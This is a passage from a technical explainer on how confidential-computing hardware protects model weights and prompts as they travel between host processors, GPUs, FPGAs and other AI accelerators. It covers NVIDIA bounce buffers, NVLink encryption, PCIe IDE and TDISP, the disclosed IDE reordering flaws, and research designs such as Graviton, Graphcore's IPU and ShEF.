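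A key also wears out gradually with use, even if no IV repeats. Under one key, AES turns different inputs into different outputs, so the keystream never contains the same 16-byte block twice. A truly random stream eventually would. After *q* blocks, the chance that a random stream would have repeated itself is about

*q*² / 2¹²⁹

This number also limits the attacker's advantage, which measures how well an attacker could use the lack of repeats to tell the ciphertext from random data. Encrypting the 70 GB model once takes about 4.4 billion blocks, which limits the advantage to roughly 3 in 10²⁰. If a single key encrypted 10 GB every second for a year, the advantage would still be under one in a million. Telling ciphertext from random data would not by itself let an attacker read the weights.

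NVIDIA still treats the limit as real. In 2024 it promised confidentiality only up to the limits in NIST's specification of AES-GCM, after which the customer had to restart the VM to get new keys. It has since added key rotation, which replaces keys during a session. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, a reference page for its management software, expresses the threshold for rotation as an attacker advantage, with a minimum and a maximum. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that the software replaces keys automatically. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list rotation as unsupported on Blackwell and in the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, and customers there had to relaunch the VM. On the figures above, the gradual weakening of keys with use would hardly matter to a long-running service, but running out of IVs could interrupt it.

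### How commands reach the GPU

Commands also need protection, because a host that could edit them might make the GPU copy a user's data out of the protected region or run a different kernel on that data.

On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes a batch of commands to a buffer in host memory and adds the buffer's address to a circular queue. It then advances the pointer that marks the end of the queue and writes to a register, called the doorbell, to alert the GPU. The last command in the batch raises a counter, which the driver watches to see when the work is done. If all of this were unprotected in shared memory, the host could point the queue at its own commands.

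The kernel-mode driver sends the GSP commands that set up and manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues found codes for 1,588 types of these commands in NVIDIA's development kit. The driver encrypts the contents of each command in private memory, then places the command in a queue in shared memory. The GSP fetches the command, checks the tag and decrypts the contents. Each command's header stays in plaintext, which reveals some information.

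The GSP also moves small amounts of data for the driver. To read from the protected region, the driver sends a request to the GSP, which encrypts the data and copies it into shared memory. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 such transfers during the lifetime of one VM, each between 8 and 4,096 bytes. Model weights do not normally move this way.

#### From signed commands to encrypted ones

The other engines need work queues that the host cannot touch, and these naturally belong in the protected region. The firewall that blocks the host from that region also blocks the VM, so the VM must send an engine a command to write there. But no protected queue exists yet to carry that command.

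SEC2 avoids this problem by accepting signed commands from an unprotected queue. Gu and colleagues traced the process in the UVM driver, which opens one SEC2 channel and signs its commands with an HMAC key. The queue and commands are in plaintext in shared memory, but the host can read them without harm because they are standard set-up commands that contain no secrets. The host can tamper with the queue, but it cannot sign its own commands, and SEC2 checks each command's signature before running it.

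The signed commands create 16 launch channels, enough for 16 jobs at once, with their queues inside the protected region. Each channel alternates between two batches of commands. SEC2 installs one batch during set-up, and it never changes. The driver writes the other batch anew for each job, and the fixed batch decrypts it from shared memory into the protected region.

For example, the driver might need to update the GPU's page tables for a range of addresses:

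1. It picks a free launch channel, encrypts the page-table commands with that channel's key and puts them in shared memory.
2. It writes a short batch that gives the location of those commands, encrypts this batch as well and puts it in shared memory.
3. The fixed batch, already in the protected region, decrypts the short one.
4. The short batch decrypts the page-table commands, places them in the queue of another copy engine and starts them.
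5. The engines encrypt their progress counters and write them to shared memory, where the driver picks them up and decrypts them.

A companion channel then moves the launch channel's queue forward by two places, so the next job starts with the fixed batch again. After set-up, the host sees both the commands and the counters on this route only as ciphertext.

#### What CUDA does is less certain

The UVM driver manages memory, while the model's matrix multiplications come from the closed-source CUDA library. Gu and colleagues could see the library call OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, and collect two sets of keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, but they could not see how CUDA launches a kernel. In their assessment of six data paths, they marked the confidentiality and integrity of the CUDA path as unknown.

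They did work out what a secure design would have to do, but labelled the result as speculation. Weights, inputs and compiled kernels are large, so the copy engines would probably move them through the bounce buffer as described above. A kernel's arguments and launch settings are small, and on an ordinary GPU the host writes them across the bus in plaintext. In confidential mode, the library would have to encrypt them and leave them in shared memory for an engine such as SEC2 to fetch. The queues would have to be either in the protected region or encrypted outside it, perhaps with the same launch channels as UVM.

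NVIDIA's account broadly agrees. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that data, commands and kernels all travel encrypted, and their slides show a "secure work launch" path into the GPU. Outsiders have not seen the mechanism itself, so the evidence that kernel launches are protected consists of NVIDIA's statements and the keys that CUDA collects.

Based on timings and system call traces on a B200, Asad and Grunseid conclude that every kernel submission goes to the GSP over its encrypted command channel. This is hard to reconcile with the H100 study by Gu and colleagues, which found that only the kernel-mode driver talks to the GSP and that CUDA handles launches largely without it. Gu and colleagues have more direct evidence because they intercepted the GSP's messages, but they used a different generation of GPU and older drivers, so both conclusions may be correct for the systems tested.

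### Several GPUs

A model too big for one GPU has to be spread over several, which exchange intermediate results as they process each token. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs exchange these results over NVLink, a fast direct connection, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. The results come from users' prompts, so these connections need protection as well as the PCIe link.

NVIDIA originally planned to use bounce buffers for traffic between GPUs as well. In the design that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented in March 2023, the driver gives the GPUs a shared key. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it over NVLink into a small part of the receiving GPU's memory outside its protected region. The receiving GPU then decrypts the data into the protected region. This requires an extra copy and prevents programs from letting one GPU read another's memory directly.

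The first general release, in February 2024, supported only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. It gives all eight GPUs and the server's four NVSwitches to a single confidential VM. Traffic between the VM and each GPU still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA says in its announcement of the mode that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

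How much this matters depends on who could read the traffic. No other tenant has a GPU on the same switches, and the firewalls still keep the host's software out of the GPUs' protected memory. Gu and colleagues point out that someone who can intercept traffic on the NVLinks or at the switches could read or alter it. No one appears to have demonstrated such an interception, but a customer who chose confidential computing to guard against people with physical access to the server gets less protection from Protected PCIe than from a single H100.

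Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA's support staff explain that this hardware encrypts and decrypts at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but that month's release notes still allowed only one GPU per VM. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running large models on such a system.

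NVIDIA blocks NVLink multicast on confidential Blackwell systems. Multicast lets a GPU send data once and have an NVSwitch copy it to several others, so programs that use it have to fall back on slower methods. Encryption may not be the only reason for the block, because Protected PCIe also blocks multicast, even though its NVLink traffic is in plaintext.

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the encryption from a single server to a whole rack. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, including the NVLink connections between them.

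## How does encryption built into PCIe work, and is it in use?

PCIe has built-in encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which runs in the bus hardware at each end of the connection. A companion protocol, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), lets a confidential VM give a device access to its private memory. Together they would make bounce buffers unnecessary, because the accelerator could read the weights directly from private memory, and the PCIe hardware would encrypt them in transit. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have designed hardware for this, but NVIDIA's published configurations still use bounce buffers, and by mid-2026 the standard Linux kernel had only part of the necessary software.

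### Inside an encrypted packet

PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, added IDE as an optional feature in late 2021. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, connects the timing with cloud computing. An attacker probing the buses inside a server seemed very unlikely when companies ran their own data centres with their own staff, but many now rent machines in data centres run by others. IDE is meant to stop an attacker who has a bus analyzer, an interposer card or control of a PCIe switch (a chip that connects several devices to one port).

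PCIe handles a packet in three layers. The transaction layer builds the packet, the data link layer adds an error check and resends packets that arrive damaged, and the physical layer turns the bits into electrical signals. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), IDE works between the transaction and data link layers. The data link layer therefore handles packets that are already encrypted. If an attacker forces it to resend a packet, it sends the same ciphertext again.

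An encrypted write has four main parts:

| Part | Contents | What someone on the bus can do |
|---|---|---|
| IDE prefix | Stream number, key set and the T-bit, which marks trusted traffic | Read it, but not change it undetected |
| Header | Packet type, length, address, sender's ID and request tag | Read it, but not change it undetected |
| Payload | Up to 512 bytes in the earlier example | Neither read it nor change it undetected |
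| Authentication tag | 12 bytes | Read it, but not compute a valid one |

(The request tag, which matches a reply to its request, has nothing to do with the authentication tag.)

Intel (2023), in its specification for TDX Connect, the company's version of TDISP, explains that IDE uses AES-GCM with the payload as the plaintext and the header as "additional authenticated data". GCM leaves such data readable but includes it in the polynomial that produces the authentication tag. The header and prefix together take 20 bytes, which need two 16-byte blocks, *A*₁ and *A*₂. A full 512-byte payload has 32 blocks, so *n* is 32 in the formula:

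*T* = *A*₁·*H*ⁿ⁺³ ⊕ *A*₂·*H*ⁿ⁺² ⊕ *C*₁·*H*ⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ … ⊕ *C*ₙ·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H* ⊕ *E*(*J*₀)

IDE keeps 12 of the 16 bytes of the result as the tag. If an attacker changes the address in a header to send a user's data somewhere else, *A*₁ or *A*₂ changes and the tag no longer matches. A read request contains no data, so IDE only authenticates it. IDE encrypts the data in the reply.

PCIe packet headers have to stay readable because switches use them to route packets, so someone recording the bus can still see where each packet goes and how long it is. The addresses reveal a little more about what the program is doing with direct access, when they point to the VM's private memory, than with bounce buffers, when they point to the shared buffer.

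### Link streams and selective streams

A stream is an encrypted connection between two ports, with its own keys. A link stream, one of two types, joins two ports with nothing between them and can cover everything that crosses the link. If the route to the accelerator runs through a switch, each leg needs its own link stream. The switch then decrypts every packet and encrypts it again, so it has access to the plaintext. One advantage, Solomon points out, is that a link stream fails to start if someone secretly inserts a switch between two ports that are meant to be directly connected.

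A selective stream runs from the processor's port to the accelerator through any switches between them. The switches read the headers and pass the rest along unchanged. They have no keys, so an attacker who controls a switch can copy ciphertext or drop packets but cannot decrypt the traffic. Intel requires selective streams for TDISP devices, so customers do not have to trust the switches.

The port uses registers to decide which packets belong to a selective stream. One pair of registers holds a range of addresses for matching reads and writes. Another holds a range of device IDs for matching replies and messages routed by ID. In Intel's first version, a full 16-lane connection supports up to four selective streams. If the server's maker splits the connection into four ports, each port supports only one stream, and if it is split into eight, none of the ports supports any.

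### How the keys get there and how they change

The host and the device first set up an SPDM session. The host's security manager uses that session to send the device the stream keys in a KEY_PROG message, and the device acknowledges them. The manager also writes the same keys into the processor's port. A further message, K_SET_GO, makes the device start using them.

Each stream has three sub-streams, one each for requests that need no reply (mostly writes), requests that need a reply (mostly reads), and the replies themselves. PCIe lets writes overtake reads so that traffic cannot lock up. If the whole stream shared one counter, a packet that legitimately overtook another would arrive with the wrong count, and the receiver would reject it. Each sub-stream therefore has its own counter and key in each direction, which makes six keys per stream. As on NVIDIA's GPUs, the counter determines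 the IV.

The hardware can hold two sets of keys. The security manager loads new keys into the idle set while traffic continues under the old one. The sender then flips a bit in the IDE prefix, which makes the receiver switch to the new set starting with that packet. A long-running model server could use this to get new keys without a restart.

### Why encrypting the wire is not enough

Suppose a customer's confidential VM uses a GPU that has an IDE stream to the server's processor. The hypervisor sends a command to read the GPU's memory. The command's address falls within the stream's range, so the processor's port encrypts the command and adds a valid authentication tag. The packet passes every check at the GPU, because IDE proves which port sent it but not which software on the host wrote it. Intel confirms that packets from software outside any confidential VM use the same key as the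 rest.

Similarly, in the opposite direction, IDE protects a GPU's request on its way to the processor but doesn't control whether that GPU may read a particular VM's private memory. Existing confidential VMs solve this by blocking all devices from their private memory, which is why they need bounce buffers.

PCI-SIG published version 1.0 of TDISP in July 2022, after almost two years of work. TDISP is built around the TEE device interface, the part of a device that one VM can own. This can be the whole device or a virtual function, which is one of several smaller devices that a single card presents to the host so that several VMs can share the card. The host's ordinary driver keeps control of the card's physical function, which manages the card as a whole, but TDISP forbids the physical function from tampering with the security of the virtual functions.

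Two security managers enforce the rules, one on the device and one on the host, outside the hypervisor's control. They exchange SPDM messages through a mailbox on the device, which the host's ordinary software controls. According to AMD's (2023) white paper on SEV-TIO, its version of TDISP, this software takes an encrypted message from the host's security manager, writes it to the mailbox and brings back the reply. The software can fail to deliver messages, but it has no key to read or forge them.

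### From unlocked to running

Each interface is always in one of four states: Unlocked, Locked, Run or Error. For a customer who rents a confidential VM with an accelerator, the process goes like this:

1. The interface starts in the Unlocked state. The operator's software can configure it freely, but the interface cannot reach any VM's private memory.
2. The operator requests a lock. From then on, nobody can change a setting that affects security without pushing the interface into the Error state. It also cannot start DMA yet.
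3. The VM examines the device. It gets a certificate chain that shows who made the device, an attestation report with measurements of the firmware, and an interface report that lists where the device's registers should appear in memory.
4. If everything is in order, the VM accepts the registers and allows DMA to its private memory. The interface moves to Run, and work can start.
5. When the VM finishes, or the operator takes the device back, the interface returns to Unlocked. The device has to erase the customer's data first.

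The lock prevents the operator from showing the VM a safe configuration and changing it after the check. The hypervisor still sets up the VM's view of the device's registers, so it could swap two pages of registers or point one of them to a different device. The VM would then write a secret to the wrong place. To prevent this, both companies have the VM compare the interface report with the actual layout before it accepts each page.

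Intel's security manager lets the operator's hypervisor send the messages that lock or stop an interface, but only the customer's VM can send the message that starts it. The operator can therefore take the accelerator away at any time, which neither company treats as a breach, but cannot give it access to the customer's memory.

#### The T-bit and direct access

Once the interface is running, the T-bit in the IDE prefix distinguishes the VM's packets from the hypervisor's. The processor sets it to 1 only if the access came through a confidential VM's own page tables. The hypervisor can't generate such an access, so the command in the earlier example would leave the port with the T-bit at 0, and the GPU would reject it. An attacker on the bus can't flip the bit undetected because the authentication tag covers it.

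The bit alone does not separate one confidential VM from another. If two confidential VMs each own a virtual function on the same card, both functions use the same stream and keys. On the host, page tables block each VM from the other's registers, and the IOMMU blocks each function from the other VM's memory. On the card, separation depends entirely on the device's maker.

To load the 70 GB example model, the GPU sends read requests with the T-bit set, each giving an address in the VM's private memory. The IOMMU checks that the requesting interface and the requested page both belong to this VM. The memory controller decrypts the weights with the VM's memory key, and the PCIe port encrypts them again with the stream key. Between these two steps the weights are in plaintext, but only inside the processor chip. The GPU decrypts each reply when it arrives. The driver no longer has to encrypt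 the model and copy it piece by piece through a shared buffer.

The drawback of direct access is that the GPU can read private memory unrelated to the model, perhaps including the key that decrypts the weights file. With a bounce buffer, it can read only what the driver sends it. An attacker who takes over the GPU through a firmware flaw may therefore reach the rest of the VM, though how much the GPU can reach depends on the host's design.

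### Intel's and AMD's versions

TDISP standardises the device's side, so one accelerator should work with processors from either company. Intel and AMD built the host's side differently:

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| Host's security manager | The TDX module, software in a protected mode of the main processor, with a small helper VM for SPDM | The AMD Secure Processor, a separate coprocessor |
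| Record of who owns each interface | Tracking tables in memory that only the TDX module controls | A Secure Device Table that the hypervisor cannot write |
| VM's control over the IOMMU | Accepts or refuses mappings that the hypervisor proposes | Sends commands through a virtual IOMMU of its own |
| Can the VM limit a device to part of its private memory? | Not in the first version | Yes, with its own page tables |

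The last row matters most if the accelerator is compromised. In Intel's first version, the device can access the same private memory as the VM, and the VM cannot restrict that access. AMD's design lets the VM give the IOMMU a separate set of page tables for the device, which could expose only the weights. This only helps if the VM's operating system uses those tables more carefully than the operating systems that Markettos and colleagues attacked.

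Intel's first version has other limits that affect AI servers. Trusted traffic between two devices has to pass through the processor, so a network card cannot send it to a GPU by the shorter route through a switch. Interrupts, the signals a device uses to get the processor's attention, are not protected. Before moving a running VM to another server, an operator has to remove its trusted devices. Both companies published these designs in March 2023 and warned that the finished products might differ.

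### Three flaws in the standard

On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles the disclosure of security flaws across many companies, published a description of three flaws in IDE. The flaws are in the specification, so hardware that follows it can still have them. All three involve genuine packets that arrive at the wrong time, and none breaks AES or exposes a key.

CVE-2025-9612 is a reordering flaw that AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes to insufficient guidance on packet order and unique request tags. Suppose an accelerator writes an answer into host memory, and the host then reads a status register to check whether the answer is complete. PCIe requires the write to arrive before the reply that confirms it. But the write and the reply belong to different sub-streams, each with its own counter, so an attacker can hold back the write and let the reply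 through while both counters remain correct. Without a further check at the receiving port, the host would read whatever the buffer contained before.

CVE-2025-9613 comes from reusing a request tag too soon. Suppose the host sends a read request with tag 7, and an attacker holds back the reply. The host times out and reuses tag 7 for a different read. The attacker then releases the old reply. It is still the next one in its sub-stream, so it decrypts correctly. Its tag also matches a pending request, so the host accepts it as the reply to the second read. If the two reads belonged to different VMs, one could receive the other's data.

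An attacker can exploit CVE-2025-9614 when an operator reassigns a device from one customer to another. The attacker delays one of the first customer's writes until after the switch. If nobody has cleared the old packets from the stream or changed its keys, the write arrives with a valid authentication tag, and the receiver may process it as part of the second customer's session. Changing the keys at every handover would stop this, because the receiver could no longer decrypt the old packet.

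AMD rates each flaw as low severity, 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attack is complex and requires high privileges on the machine. That is reassuring for a company that runs its own server, but a confidential VM is supposed to withstand an operator who already has those privileges. The scores also assume a limited effect on data, which applies no matter who runs the server. Neither notice reports an attack on a real system.

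The CERT Coordination Center contacted 25 companies and organisations. It lists Intel and AMD as affected, and NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight as not affected. The other 19, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no known status when it published the notice. AMD said its EPYC 9005 server processors and their embedded versions may be affected. NVIDIA did not explain its status. Its bounce buffers don't depend on IDE, but this may not be the whole reason.

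PCI-SIG has drafted a correction called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (a TLP is a transaction layer packet). It will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5.0 hardware. Customers should receive it as firmware, although the CERT Coordination Center expects hardware changes too. In the meantime, customers are unlikely to notice an attack, because IDE works below the level that operating systems and applications can observe.

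### What works in late 2026

Direct access requires support from the processor, any switches, the accelerator and its firmware, the driver, the hypervisor and the VM's operating system. A switch only has to pass selective streams through. Hardware support came first. AMD's notice implies that its EPYC 9005 processors include IDE, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell GPUs as capable of IDE and TDISP.

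#### Linux

Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, submitted the code in December 2025, and the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* records that it was merged. The code sets up IDE through a security manager, and so far only AMD's has a driver. TDISP support is still a skeleton. Williams describes assigning trusted devices to confidential VMs as the next phase.

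Linux could in principle install the IDE keys itself, without a security manager, but Williams gives two reasons against this. First, a confidential VM will later need a trusted source to verify that the device is genuine, and it can't rely on the host's copy of Linux for that. Second, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to put keys into the PCIe port.

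The first stage is already useful to a company that runs models on its own AMD server and trusts its own software. The company can use link encryption to protect a suitable accelerator against an interposer. A customer who rents a confidential VM gains much less, because the VM cannot yet admit the device.

Support for Intel processors took longer. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, posted 31 patches in March 2026 to add link encryption for TDX Connect. Xu hoped to get them into Linux 7.1 but called the target "quite aggressive", and they missed that release. The driver attaches to a virtual device named tdx_host, and the patch by Gao (2026) that creates this device entered a development branch only in May, after 7.1 had closed to new features.

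It is less clear whether Linux 7.2 includes the link encryption patches. Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, presents updates to the TDX module without a reboot as the biggest change. The summary does not mention link encryption, but Xu had planned to send those patches by a different route. Even if they are in 7.2, they cover only link encryption, which TDISP requires.

A modified kernel or a cloud company's own hypervisor could offer direct access before the standard Linux kernel does. NVIDIA's August 2025 instructions for Intel servers call for a modified kernel from a vendor, and large cloud companies often run their own hypervisors.

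#### NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper is slightly inconsistent about whether Blackwell can use IDE with TDISP yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it in one passage as an alternative to bounce buffers, given a compatible processor and supported firmware and drivers, but in another they describe it as something for the future. Every confidential mode listed in NVIDIA's release notes from the same month uses a bounce buffer, so the alternative was not yet available in that version of the software.

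Newer sources don't show a change. Asad and Grunseid still found bounce buffers on a B200 in June 2026. NVIDIA also tested the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, with driver version 595. Its report on that test, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, lists reduced bandwidth between processor and GPU as one of the two main overheads of confidential mode and doesn't mention IDE or TDISP. The test server had an Intel processor and ran Linux 6.17, and Linux had no support for link encryption until version 6.19.

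Intel is still developing its support. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that the company would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and focus on TDX, with additions including trusted I/O. So a customer who rents a confidential GPU today should assume that the traffic goes through a bounce buffer unless the provider can show otherwise.

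### Vera Rubin and a link that isn't PCIe

In NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, the host processor, called Vera, is also NVIDIA's own design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, each Vera processor connects to its GPUs at 1.8 TB/s through NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip connection, rather than PCIe. This link is about seven times as fast as PCIe 6.0. Even at half that rate, the 70 GB example model would cross in less than a tenth of a second. IDE and TDISP are PCIe protocols, so whether other servers use them doesn't show how this link is protected.

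StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* and VentureBeat both report that the rack encrypts "every bus", which implies that it also encrypts NVLink-C2C.

The processor matters as much as the links. Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell requires an Intel or AMD host, but NVIDIA's Vera processor has its own confidential computing feature. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA said at a briefing that this feature makes possible the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack.

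"Every bus" describes the extent of the encryption but leaves open which cipher protects NVLink-C2C, whether headers stay readable as they do in IDE, and how a GPU gets permission to read a VM's private memory. The answers depend on NVIDIA, which makes the processor, the GPU and the link between them. On an Intel or AMD server, the processor's maker controls one end of the connection, and PCI-SIG's members can examine the protocol.

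## How do FPGAs and other inference chips protect the same traffic?

Most accelerators have no hardware for decrypting what the host sends them. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives NVIDIA's A100 as an example. Researchers have tried adding decryption on the accelerator chip, in circuits that a customer loads onto an FPGA, and in a separate controller in front of the accelerator. Others leave the link unencrypted and change the host's processor so that only approved software can use the accelerator.

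The location of the decryption matters because the data is in plaintext from there on. A probe anywhere on the PCIe bus picks up only ciphertext if the accelerator chip does the decrypting, but if a controller does it a few centimetres earlier, a probe between the controller and the chip picks up the weights.

### Decrypting inside the accelerator

#### Graviton

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed a confidential GPU four years before the H100, starting from a problem that encrypting the bus doesn't solve. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes the page tables, so a compromised driver can map a page of one customer's weights into another customer's program, which can then read them.

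Graviton keeps the page tables in a part of GPU memory that the host can't access. The driver still sets where data should go, but it has to request each change to the tables from the GPU's command processor, the unit that reads the host's commands and passes them to the GPU's engines. The command processor records the owner of every 4 KB page, doesn't map a page that belongs to someone else, and wipes pages before another customer gets them. To release a page that is still in use, the driver needs an authentication code from the owner's software. The records take up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

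The driver has no key to a customer's command queue, so it sends page-table requests through its own queue. The command processor doesn't let that queue copy data or run kernels, because the driver could use either to read a customer's memory.

Customers' commands arrive encrypted with AES-GCM, and the command processor decrypts them. Weights and inputs take a different route because the GPU has no AES hardware for bulk data:

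1. The customer's software copies a small decryption kernel to the GPU in plaintext.
2. It asks the command processor for a keyed hash of that kernel, to check that nobody altered it on the way.
3. The GPU copies the encrypted weights into its memory.
4. The kernel checks the weights and decrypts them in place.

This method lets a customer change the cipher in software, but it makes copying slow. A 64 MB transfer took 177 milliseconds instead of 11, and AES running on the GPU took up half of the longer time. At that rate, the 70 GB example model would take just over three minutes to load instead of about 12 seconds.

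The command processors of existing GPUs were not programmable, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new functions in host software and ran the computation on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black. Training a small image classifier took 53% longer. Much of the extra time went to decrypting commands, which took about 3 microseconds per group. They estimated that a GPU with a hardware engine for this would need 30 nanoseconds, which would reduce the overhead to 17%. Two other programs had overheads of 26% and 33%. The design relies on a TEE on the host to hold the customer's keys, but the prototype ran without one.

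#### Graphcore's IPU

Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore put AES engines into a real chip, the GC200 IPU (Intelligence Processing Unit). *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, which also appeared at USENIX ATC as *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023). Unlike Graviton and NVIDIA's confidential mode, the design doesn't need a TEE on the host.

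An IPU can work with an untrusted host because its compiler plans the whole job in advance, including every data transfer. A GPU waits for the host to send each piece of work, so the software that sends it needs protection. With an IPU, the model owner can compile and encrypt the program on a trusted machine elsewhere, and the data owners can encrypt their data in the same way. The host stores the ciphertext and passes it on. Once the IPU has proved its identity, the owners send it their keys.

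The compiler divides the data into frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame has a 16-byte IV, the ciphertext and a 16-byte tag. When an IPU core requests a frame from host memory, an AES engine between the PCIe port and the cores decrypts the reply and checks its tag. The core then compares the frame's IV with the expected IV.

The last check is necessary because the tag shows only that a frame is genuine. If the host sends frame 12 when the core requested frame 11, the tag is valid but the IV is wrong, and the core raises an alarm. NVIDIA's GPUs detect the same substitution with counters at both ends. Fixed IVs let a data owner encrypt a dataset once and use it to train several models.

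Four AES engines keep up with a PCIe 4.0 link at full speed, and all the security additions take up less than 1% of the chip. In tests on a development board, training the largest of three image classifiers took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, an overhead of 3%. The overhead for the smallest was 58%. Nearly all of the extra time went on setting up the AES engines, which the prototype's firmware did slowly. The encrypted transfers accounted for only 1.3% of the extra time. Set-up time is fixed, so it makes up a larger share of a short job, and Vaswani and colleagues expect it to be negligible for models that train for days.

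It is less clear whether the design would suit a large language model. Vaswani and colleagues tested training on a single IPU and left inference for future work. The GC200 has about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so holding the example model would take at least 78 of them. The prototype doesn't encrypt the links between IPUs, so someone with a probe could read the intermediate results there. It also uses a separate security chip on the board to deliver the keys, and the wires from that chip are exposed too. Vaswani and colleagues say a later IPU could fix both problems by encrypting the links and moving the security chip's functions onto the IPU.

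#### Ascend-CC

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, also does not require trusting the host's processor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI systems against the most capable state attackers, contrasts it with NVIDIA's Blackwell, which depends on a TEE in the host processor to isolate its memory and verify code. In Ascend-CC, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, so a flaw in the host's TEE would not expose that memory.

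Its firmware also attests the sequence of tasks that the accelerator runs. Checking tasks one at a time can miss an attack that combines permitted steps. For example, a job may be allowed to copy weights into a working buffer and to send that buffer's contents to the host as output. Doing the first and then the second would send the weights to the host. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists the lack of protection against such combinations as a gap in current accelerators.

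### Adding decryption to an FPGA

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after it leaves the factory. The customer loads a file called a bitstream, which determines how the chip's logic blocks connect. So if an FPGA doesn't come with AES engines for encrypting its traffic with the host, the customer can add them.

#### What bitstream encryption covers

FPGAs from Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD) can load encrypted bitstreams. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) explains that the developer first stores an AES key in the chip, in permanent fuses or battery-backed memory. A security processor inside the chip uses the key to decrypt the bitstream when it loads. Competitors who obtain the encrypted bitstream or record it on its way to the chip can't copy the circuit.

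Bitstream encryption doesn't encrypt the model, because the bitstream normally contains the circuit and not the weights. If the circuit multiplies matrices, for example, the bitstream specifies where the multipliers are and how they connect. The weights arrive later, over PCIe, as input data for the circuit. By then the security processor has finished decrypting the bitstream, and it never handles the weights or the prompts, so both cross the bus in plaintext unless the designer adds other protection.

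A designer could build a tiny model's weights into the circuit, and bitstream encryption would then hide them. The weights of larger models have to be loaded from outside the chip. The Xilinx VU9P, the FPGA that Zhao and colleagues used, has about 48 MB of on-chip memory, less than a thousandth of what the example model needs.

#### The cloud provider's shell

Cloud FPGAs have a further complication. On Amazon's F1 servers, as Zhao and colleagues describe them, each FPGA contains both the customer's design and Amazon's "shell", which stays on the chip permanently and works rather like an operating system. The shell connects the customer's circuit to PCIe and to the card's 64 GB of DDR4 memory, and prevents the circuit from damaging the hardware.

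All the customer's data passes through the shell, so a malicious or compromised shell could copy it. Encryption that ended at the card's PCIe port would not prevent this, because the shell sits just behind that port. The customer needs the data to be decrypted inside their own part of the chip.

ShEF does this with a module called the Shield, which the designer places between the accelerator circuit and the shell. The keys reach it as follows:

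1. The designer builds a secret key into the Shield and encrypts the whole bitstream, so the provider can't read the key out of the file.
2. The FPGA proves its identity, and the designer sends it the key to the bitstream.
3. The data owner receives a new data key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted with the Shield's key.
4. The data owner encrypts the data with the readable copy. The host then passes the data and the encrypted copy of the key through the shell.
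5. The Shield recovers the data key and decrypts the data as the accelerator reads it.

Bitstream encryption helps protect the data here only because the bitstream contains a key. The host, the shell and the card's DDR4 memory handle only ciphertext.

#### Choosing the size of a chunk

The designer can adjust the Shield to suit the model. The Shield encrypts memory in chunks, each with its own 16-byte tag, and has to fetch a whole chunk to check its tag. The tags add 25% to the data with 64-byte chunks and 0.4% with 4,096-byte chunks, but reading a single number from a 4,096-byte chunk means fetching and checking all of it. Large chunks suit weights, which a neural network reads in long runs, and small ones suit intermediate results.

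Intermediate results also need protection against replay. The accelerator writes to the same address many times, and an attacker could put back an old value together with its old, valid tag. The Shield therefore counts the writes to each chunk and includes the count in the tag. In one test, the counters for 1 MB of intermediate results took 16 KB of on-chip memory. Weights don't change while the model runs, so they don't need counters.

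Zhao and colleagues measured five programs on F1 servers:

| Program | Run time compared with no Shield |
|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 1.20 to 1.35 times |
| Handwritten digit recognition | 1.85 to 3.15 times |
| Image transformation | 1.41 to 2.22 times |
| LeNet, a small neural network | 3.20 to 3.83 times |
| Bitcoin mining | Almost unchanged |

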